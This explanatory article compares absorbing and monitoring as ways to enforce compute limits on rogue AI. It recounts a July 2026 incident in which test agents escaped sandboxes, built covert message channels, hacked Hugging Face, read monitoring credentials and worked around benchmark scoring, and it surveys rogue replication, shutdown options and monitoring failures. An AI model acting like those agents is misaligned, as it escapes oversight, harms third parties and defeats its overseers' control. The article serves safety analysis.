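# Absorb or monitor as two ways to enforce limits on rogue AI

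## What it means to absorb or to monitor

A rogue AI pursues aims its operators did not authorise, and they cannot readily stop it. Researchers and governments have proposed limits to keep such systems from arising or spreading, including caps on the size of the AI that anyone may train and rules about who may buy the necessary chips. A limit needs an enforcer, such as a government, a group of allied states or an international agency. The enforcer can absorb the resources a violation would need by owning, holding, occupying or destroying them. Or it can monitor the resources, leaving them in other hands, watching them and responding when it detects a violation. Diplomats faced much the same choice in 1946, between putting atomic facilities under international ownership and inspecting them. Most real schemes do some of each, and "absorb" and "monitor" are plain descriptions rather than established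 terms in the field.

### What a rogue AI needs

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) follows the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in using "rogue AI" to mean AI that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses the related term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside effective control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Neither definition requires malice. The subject stopped being purely hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

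Whatever its aims, an AI needs chips to run on, electricity to power them, network access to reach other machines, and money to rent any computing power it cannot steal. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical case that involves all of these. An agent inside a company's research systems files legitimate-looking requests for more computing time. It uses compromised credentials to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside cloud service. It then pays for more computing from cryptocurrency accounts, which it had filled by collecting rewards that companies offer for reports of security flaws. By the time researchers try to isolate the system, several copies are running elsewhere.

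An enforcer could in principle target any of these resources. Money is a poor target on its own because cryptocurrency is easy to exchange for goods and services. Electricity comes from many places, and a data centre can generate its own. Most proposals therefore focus on compute, the hardware and processing time used to train or run AI.

### Why compute is the usual target

The standard argument goes back to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), who compared compute with the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large, power-hungry data centre. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their performance.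 It is also excludable, because whoever physically holds a chip can stop others from using it, most crudely by unplugging the power or network cable, and two users cannot use the same processing time. A published algorithm, by contrast, takes almost no effort to copy, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

Finally, few firms make the hardware. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in turn relies on ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits.

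Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour using compute as a lever but warn that its usefulness may not last, since better algorithms could cut the amount of compute that dangerous AI needs and more countries could learn to make their own chips. The argument is also weaker for running a finished model than for training one, which is a serious gap if a rogue AI already exists. Sastry and colleagues concede that a single copy can run on relatively little hardware, which makes it extremely hard to find.

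Another objection is that controls on chips burden everyone else. *Draconian measures can increase the risk* rejects the common comparison between chips and uranium, which governments have controlled for decades. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can control the uranium without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips are themselves a general-purpose technology, so controls on them affect users directly.

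### Where the line goes

Developers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. A government's rule about compute applies above a set amount, called a compute threshold, where a violation becomes possible. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this rule and a 2023 US reporting rule, revoked in January 2025, both relied on figures that developers supplied.

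Nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, and any fixed limit goes out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to moving it. One response is to set the limit very low on purpose. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, suggests a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia. The reasoning is that too low a limit hampers a few people's projects, while too high a limit could kill everyone. That is a reasonable way to choose a limit under uncertainty if one accepts the premise about extinction. A low limit also makes the enforcer's job much larger, because nine chips can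 be hidden in far more places than nine thousand can.

### The condition for absorbing

Absorbing works if the compute left outside the enforcer's control (U) is less than the compute a violation needs (V), that is, if U < V.

Suppose the world has one million identical AI chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the forbidden act is a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP finished within 180 days. One chip performs about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations in that time, so the run needs roughly 1,600 chips. If an enforcer holds 999,000 chips, the 1,000 left outside are too few for the run, and the condition holds. If it holds 998,000, or 99.8 percent of the total, it leaves 2,000 outside, and a violator who gathers most of them can complete the run.

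The example leaves out two difficulties. First, V falls as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same result, 800 chips suffice, and the enforcer with 999,000 chips has failed even though it has lost none. Second, a violator may take longer than 180 days, and 1,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 289 days. The enforcer therefore has to plan for the longest run that anyone would plausibly attempt.

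Absorbing therefore depends on completeness, which is hard to establish because the enforcer cannot count resources it has not found. Barnett and Scher list the number of AI chips that governments could not quickly locate as an open research question. Hidden capacity, meaning resources that are unknown to the enforcer and sufficient for a violation, defeats absorbing however firmly the enforcer holds the rest. Once in place, however, absorbing requires little political action, because a violator runs short of chips without anyone having to prove an accusation or assemble a coalition.

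### The condition for monitoring

Monitoring works if the enforcer detects the violation and the time to detect it (D) plus the time to respond (R) is shorter than the breakout time (B), or D + R < B. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get from the first forbidden step to an irreversible result.

Suppose that in the same invented world a company openly runs a data centre with 10,000 chips and promises not to train anything above 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run that breaks the promise would take about 29 days. Inspectors visit every 14 days and never miss a violation, and the agency can cut the power 10 days after a bad report. In the worst case, the agency stops the run after 24 days. If the company disputes the finding and the agency takes 21 days to act instead, the total rises to 35 days, and the company finishes the model about six days before the power is cut, even though the inspectors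 did nothing wrong.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a version of this inequality to two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. If the country that is behind secretly resumes, the leader has to detect the advance and restart its own program before the rival catches up, unless the pause ends first. The time available shrinks even when both sides comply, because chips keep accumulating. In Gan's illustrative model, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. A system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. The figures come from an assumed scenario, but the time available would shrink wherever hardware keeps growing under a frozen limit.

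A fast response also requires a willingness to act. Writing about nuclear arms control, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects the gains from cheating to outweigh the consequences. "Detecting violations is not enough", he wrote the following year, in a passage that Roberts (2001) quotes and examines in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé doubted that merely restoring the earlier military balance would deter anyone, since a cheat who was caught would be no worse off than before. He thought the injured side had to be ready to go further and bear the expense. Roberts adds that in treaties with many members, states that a violation does not threaten have little reason to help punish it.

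Gan models the same requirement as a comparison of payoffs. After a timely warning, the leader restarts only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added development cost and risk of catastrophe. In his example, the position is worth 1.2 units of value, against 0.8 for the cost and risk together. Gan chose these values for illustration. A government more afraid of the technology might well conclude that restarting is worse, and its rival could guess this.

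Enforcement is also harder when the violator is the AI itself. A state that weighs costs and benefits can be deterred without certain detection. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable, although a state that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) expresses doubt that threats would influence a capable AI outside human control, especially one that had secured its own compute and energy. If they would not, the enforcer has to actually catch the violation. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of an undetected breakout to 5 percent over the same 12 months takes nearly eight times as much monitoring. Threats are still of some use against the companies and governments that might build or shelter such a system.

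The EU now offers a working example of monitoring backed by the power to respond. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. A few days earlier, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The powers are considerable on paper, but it is unclear whether 36 people can use them quickly.

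### How the methods mix

Each method needs some of the other. An enforcer that has absorbed a hundred thousand chips must monitor for misuse by insiders, who include its employees and any AI systems it may run on the chips. The agent in *Signals in the Noise*, for example, begins inside its developer's infrastructure, with access that the developer gave it. An enforcer that monitors also needs some power to seize chips or switch them off, or R has no end. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions an arrangement that deliberately combines the two methods, in which rival parties jointly build and physically secure neutral data centres so that sensitive computation can take place where each side can check it.

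Absorbing can also give monitoring more time to work. The company with 10,000 chips broke out in 29 days, before an agency that needed 35 days could stop it. A violator with 1,000 hidden chips needs 289 days, so the same agency would stop it well before then, provided it found the chips.

Export denial, in which a government forbids the sale of chips to a rival, is hard to classify. It belongs on the absorbing side because it works by keeping chips out of the rival's reach and fails when chips get through anyway. But the government does not own the chips, and it must still watch where they go after a legal sale. Ansari observes that export controls depend on the ability to verify the end user and detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide that ability.

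Destruction is harder to classify. *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* argues for a treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI chips. If the chips stay in use under agreed rules, a state can renounce the treaty and use its chips for forbidden work, leaving other states months, days or even less time to react. If the factories and chips are gone, rebuilding them would probably take years. Destruction counts here as absorbing because it removes the resource and because a surviving stockpile can defeat it. It could equally be called a way of lengthening B, since someone still has to watch for new factories and be willing to stop them. Unlike ownership, destruction prevents the enforcer from abusing its position by using those chips to build the forbidden AI itself.

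## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to or knew about the attack until a week after it ended. OpenAI already held the resources the agents depended on: their computers (some in a public cloud), the models' weights and the network connections. It also ran security monitoring. The incident therefore tested both absorbing and monitoring, under conditions that favoured the enforcer.

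### The break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure its models' maximum capability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. But the agents got around both limits through an internal service that supplied their software packages, using it to run an improvised message board and to reach the internet.

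OpenAI later invited three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

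The main board began with one agent's request for help on an impossible task. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and an agent that joined later assigned work that hundreds of others took on. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal production secrets, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

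Each task required an agent to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw. For many tasks, no such attack exists. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to reconstruct the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the reconstructed flags.

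OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), said the agents were looking for test solutions. Its fuller August post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives weight to both motives. The outside researchers' interpretation also has limits. They had six days on OpenAI's premises to study over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could redact non-public information, though they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without disclosing the removal.

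### The events of 19 July

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI's evaluations kept running, and agents turned back to OpenAI's research systems. On 19 July, agents in one run gained full control of a machine outside their sandbox. In a separate run, agents based on a different unreleased model regained administrator access to the package service by using material that earlier agents had left behind, and then took administrator control of a cluster of research computers. Agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

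OpenAI says these actions did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. The outside investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so this claim relies on OpenAI's word.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

People at the two companies had five separate signals that something was wrong.

| Date | Signal | Who acted on it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents posting messages and reaching the internet | An internal OpenAI team | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
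| 27 June | Alert about unusual scanning of the research network | OpenAI's on-call responders | They advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Failure of the overloaded package service | OpenAI's incident responders | They took the service offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Correlated security signals, sorted by a language model | Hugging Face | It shut the agents out |
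| 19 July | Alert about unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI's security staff | They began stopping the evaluations five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face caught the intruders within about two and a half days of their entry but did not know whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, states that the company had not identified the model behind the attack. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

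OpenAI's monitoring never directly detected the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July was about the agents' activity against OpenAI itself, and the investigation that followed revealed the connection. OpenAI's first statement, that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", is accurate only in the sense that this alert led to the discovery of the attack.

These dates allow a rough check of the condition for monitoring, D + R < B. If the breakout began when the agents regained internet access, just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, and ended with the first leak of Hugging Face's production secrets on the morning of 11 July, then B was about 77 hours. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the start, so even an instant response would have been more than a week late. Staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. Between the alert and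 that response, agents read the 956 secrets and took over the machine outside their sandbox.

Hugging Face detected the attack faster, but it relied on AI both to detect it and to work out what had happened. Its analysts had to review more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused the work because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. The analysts then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

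### Which failed first

Isolation failed first, in May. This was a failure of absorbing, since OpenAI controlled the agents' network access but not completely. An enforcer can miss a few hundred chips and still prevent a forbidden training run, which may need thousands, but an agent needs only one route to reach the internet. OpenAI had left one partly open because the agents' legitimate work required software packages.

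The internal team saw the forbidden internet access at about the time it began. On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the package service, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but they let the run continue. Iklé described this gap between detection and response in arms control, although here the enforcer only had to stop a test, without needing allies, proof for a hostile audience or a willingness to risk a war. Letting the run continue looks like the worst mistake in the sequence, but the responders could hardly have known what the agents would do two weeks later.

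The repair of 5 and 6 July dealt with the faults that staff had found and accidentally erased the message board, but it did not change what the research model had already learned. The model had trained during the weeks when that board and the internet access existed, and OpenAI believes this training had reinforced the habit of using improvised channels. Agents were back on the internet about two days after the rebuilt service came online.

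Compute was the only resource that OpenAI fully controlled, and it gave some agents far more of it for reasoning than its customers can buy. The agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to find the board. Smaller allowances would probably have meant fewer agents in the attack, but they would also have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to find out how much the models could do.

### What control of the hardware was worth

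Hugging Face could repair its own systems, replace its credentials and ask for help, but it could not switch the agents off. It got Modal, a cloud company, to cut the agents off from a customer's sandbox they were using as a base, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI was able to act against the agents itself, and did so without anyone's permission. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running and later moved the research model's weights into restricted storage. These measures worked because the agents were running on systems that OpenAI controlled. A copy running elsewhere would have required quite different measures.

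At about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that the outside investigation had identified as the main coordinators. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that some external process killed them, because the agents had not been discussing their allowances running out. If they are right, an accidental shutdown on OpenAI's side did more to slow the attack than any deliberate act up to that point, which shows how effective shutting agents down can be.

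Although OpenAI controlled the machines, its initial response was incomplete. It reported that it had shut down all workloads using that family of models by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert. An enforcer that controls every machine still has to know what is running on them. Until 19 July, OpenAI had the means to stop the agents but did not know that it needed to. The agents were therefore only partly rogue, because OpenAI could stop them once it decided to.

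### What changed afterwards

OpenAI tightened both isolation and monitoring. It cut outbound network access across its research systems and placed high-risk work behind two independent layers of network controls. It also extended monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. Before July, this monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. By late August, OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

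Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the 27 June alert had counted as severe, this rule would have stopped the run, because responders knew the alert was real. OpenAI is also building a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responds.

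OpenAI states that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A response within an hour or so would have come in time. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence about how they would perform against a different kind of attack.

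These measures slowed OpenAI's own work. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. In September, amid wider calls from the industry to slow down, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any such run at the frontier continues.

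In late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a wider system with four automated layers. These are, in order, probes that read a model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its behaviour, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. Human responders follow the automated layers. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its later GPT-6 Astra. It tests the system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

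Throughout these events, OpenAI was supervising itself. On 16 November 2026, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's August technical report had called the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That position is harder to defend because the same report records the sightings in May, the decision of 27 June and the administrator-level break-in that responders found on 5 July, two days before the evaluations resumed.

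## Options for stopping an AI that has spread across the internet

If copies of a rogue AI were running on other people's computers in many countries, nobody could simply switch them off the way OpenAI switched off its agents in July 2026. Researchers have considered using software to take over the computers such an AI needs or to hunt the AI down. The most extreme options they have considered are shutting down the internet and destroying electronics with nuclear weapons. Nobody has tried any of these against a real rogue AI, so the evidence consists of technical analysis, argument and one series of crisis exercises.

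### How a rogue AI could keep itself running

In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes described a threat model for METR called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, use it to acquire compute, run more copies of themselves and resist shutdown. Such agents might not need to be especially capable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a swarm of unsophisticated agents that is hard to eradicate because it is spread across cloud services and consumer devices.

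He contrasts the swarm with a highly capable system that has only just escaped and still depends on computers that investigators can identify. This early period is the breakout time B in the condition for monitoring. Once the AI has spare copies elsewhere, cutting off any one computer no longer stops it.

The copies still need suitable hardware. A model with five terabytes of weights, for example, would need the combined memory of about eight servers with eight H100 chips each. It could hardly run on a home computer, so it would have to rent or steal time in data centres. To stop it from renting, authorities would have to check everyone who rents even a few AI servers, which are an ordinary commercial product. Smaller models need much less hardware, and as they become more capable, a rogue AI can run in more places.

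Later evidence bears on only part of this model. The July 2026 attack showed that agents could coordinate and break into another company's servers, but OpenAI supplied their compute throughout, so it reveals little about whether agents could pay for their own compute or keep copies running elsewhere. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined where an escape might begin by assessing the risk of rogue deployments among the AI agents that such companies use internally. An agent there could start with access to far more compute than an escaped copy could easily buy.

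### Occupying its computers or hunting it down

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world, or soon would, and that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considered only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. That rules out cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better than a nuclear pulse wherever authorities can identify the targets. It also rules out attempts to deter the AI or persuade it to stop.

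One option is "digital vermin", an idea that Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto any computer the rogue AI might use and fill it with useless calculations. Vermeer compares them to an invasive pest released into an ecosystem that a new form of life is taking over. This is a very literal kind of absorbing, since the vermin would take up the processing time that the rogue AI needs.

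To work, the vermin would have to break into computers and stay there. Vermeer considers this practical, because the rogue AI would presumably already have shown that software can do it. They would also have to rewrite themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures, which is much less certain. A sufficiently capable AI might wipe them out, or protect its machines against them in advance. Vermeer would like a built-in off switch but treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

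If the rogue AI needs only eight servers to run a copy, the vermin would have to occupy nearly every suitable server in the world to meet the condition for absorbing, U < V. They could more plausibly slow its growth than starve it completely. The owners of the occupied machines would lose the use of them, and if the vermin had no off switch, they would be a second self-copying program that nobody could stop. A government that built such a weapon could also turn it on a rival state's AI project.

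The other tool, "hunter/killer AI", would spread in a similar way but would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It is closer to monitoring, because it searches computers that others own and acts on what it finds. Vermeer finds it unclear whether one system could defeat an opponent that adapts and also remain under human control. An AI independent enough to win might be no easier to control than its target, and guardrails might leave it too weak.

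An AI used to fight the rogue one would have an important advantage in computing power. Its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scrounge processing time from scattered machines whose owners were trying to keep it out. Vermeer thinks this could make up for the limits imposed by the defending AI's guardrails if an AI's capability depends in practice on the compute available to it. The advantage lasts only as long as people still control the large data centres.

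Vermeer rates these AI tools as more likely to work than the other options he examines, though he calls them highly speculative. Most of the technical requirements for the vermin are still unknown.

### Cutting the network or destroying the electronics

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for a rogue AI to spread further and coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points. He judges a complete physical disconnection impossible on any useful timescale, since there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the address lookup system looks more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But a capable AI could do without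 that system by using numeric addresses directly, since it exists mainly so that people can use names instead.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to organise its removal offline, while banks, public safety services and industrial control systems were also disrupted.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take roughly 150 detonations. Buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be especially well shielded, so the attack could wreck the power grid without disabling its main targets. The AI might then recover from backups while people lacked the electricity and communications to fight it. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear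 powers. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, which seems to understate the problems.

Both measures are forms of absorbing, but they take resources away from everyone. Vermeer concludes more broadly that unilateral action is unlikely to work once a rogue AI has spread worldwide. Authorities would have to rely on rapid local and national measures planned with other countries beforehand.

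### Working out who is attacking

Such plans would also have to cover the period before anyone knows that an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that RAND began running in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials of the US National Security Council. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who had launched it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible, and that the agents had spread worldwide and were taking control of factories.

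The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. A government that guessed wrong could therefore mobilise against the country whose help it most needed. Waiting to be certain who was responsible would lengthen R, the time to respond.

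Participants identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They found that the United States had no ready plan for identifying compromised machines and shutting them down. It would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, and some of those companies are abroad. In all four runs, participants wanted the government to set up a back channel to China before any such crisis. One group noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they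 were relying on to coordinate.

Participants in two of the runs discussed building shutdown switches into networked products and raised concerns about security and civil rights. Whoever held the switches could use them against political opponents or strikers, and an AI that gained access could disable the machines people were using to resist it. Two groups also considered what to ask of the public. Some participants favoured having civilians destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

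The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of how quickly they could learn it. The organisers told participants who was responsible, and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND or elsewhere rather than current or former officials. Real attribution can be slow, and in July 2026 Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until about a week after shutting them out.

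### Containing first and removing later

Researchers have begun to write the missing plans. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) emphasises preparing and coordinating organisations. Gruetzemacher sets out two steps responders might take. They would first contain the AI by cutting it off from the infrastructure it depends on, including data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. They would then remove it before restoring service, because dormant copies could restart the emergency if service returned too early.

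Gruetzemacher would use AI tools mainly after containment, because they cannot immediately cut the rogue AI off from its infrastructure. Vermeer's example of a combined strategy reverses this order, with AI tools attacking the rogue AI before an internet shutdown. Gruetzemacher's order seems better against an AI that is spreading fast. But software that travels over the internet cannot hunt across a network that is down, so responders would have to reconnect the network in sections or carry the software to the machines.

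The right form of containment also depends on what has gone wrong. Gruetzemacher distinguishes an AI that deliberately resists control from an accident, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. He sorts incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure the response would have to restrict.

| Class | An AI that resists control | An accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
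| 0: no major restrictions | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points where a person must approve |
| 1: significant restrictions | Network shutdowns, denial of compute, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, control of compute |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns in several countries at once, separation of infrastructure across borders |

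For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are quick to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading in a crash, and nuclear plants have similar systems that shut down a reactor. Companies and regulators could install them for AI now without much political difficulty. Against an AI that resists control, he recommends deliberate escalation, in which responders keep each step in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

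The most severe measures could deprive billions of people of reliable access to food, water or medical care. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes using a measure only when the incident's damage is roughly as great as the damage the measure would cause. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to an AI that has done little harm so far and may be about to do a great deal.

The framework does not cover how to detect an incident or verify what is happening. Responders would have to know whether they faced an accident or an adversary, but Gruetzemacher does not explain how they would tell. He asks for extremely high confidence before the most drastic measures are used, yet concedes that responders may not be able to reach it quickly. He also leaves international coordination for later work, although he thinks no country could manage a widely distributed AI without either cooperating with other countries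 or violating their sovereignty.

His other main proposal is to make society more resilient, so that an AI is easier to contain and a shutdown does less harm. Robots could be designed to stop working unless human-controlled infrastructure regularly renewed their authorisation. Power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that hackers cannot bypass. Secure supplies of food and medicine would make a shutdown more survivable, so leaders would be more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher thinks such steps are politically easier than slowing AI development and that work on them could begin immediately.

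Gruetzemacher adds that resilience might deter an AI from attempting a takeover by making success less certain. This is the least convincing part of the case because, as he observes, an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might take large risks, and such an AI would have little to lose.

### Leaving a rogue AI less to take

Another form of preparation would use AI itself, long before an emergency. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. Yudkowsky had discussed a "pivotal act", in which an AI lab gains overwhelming power and uses it for a limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano objects that the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.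 This is a serious objection to any private attempt to absorb the world's compute by force.

Christiano argues that no single act needs to be decisive. Many aligned AI systems, meaning systems that do what people intend, could use up the "free energy", or untaken opportunities, that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. If aligned systems already do the work that a rogue AI could sell, it earns less money. If they find and repair security flaws first, it can steal fewer computers. Better technology for armies and police would reduce its advantage in a physical conflict. In the worst case, if defenders cannot secure every computer, aligned systems could take over the vulnerable ones before a rogue AI does. That would be a permanent version of digital vermin, and people would have to tolerate constant break-ins by friendly software.

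This is a way to absorb resources without a central owner. Companies and governments would take them up for ordinary reasons, before any crisis, and nobody would have to find the rogue AI or prove that it existed. Stronger defences would also help against people who misuse AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that a society able to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also be safe from one directed by a criminal, a rogue state or a company seeking to take over.

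The argument depends on having aligned systems of comparable ability in time. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually. He argues that before any system could decisively overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have killed people in more mundane ways or have radically advanced human research and development. But he agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful misaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere.

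One commenter on the post welcomed efforts to make society more secure but doubted how far they would go, because an intelligent adversary attacks the weakest link rather than a random one. If defenders secured 99.9 percent of 100 million computers, an attack on a random machine would have a one in a thousand chance of finding it unprotected, but an attacker that can search would have 100,000 unprotected machines to choose from. Each further gain in safety requires work on many possible points of attack.

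Ordinary rivalry may also produce the wrong defences. Great powers have reason to protect themselves from one another's spies. They have less reason to prepare for a plague that kills everyone, because none of them wants to release one, but a misaligned AI might choose that weapon.

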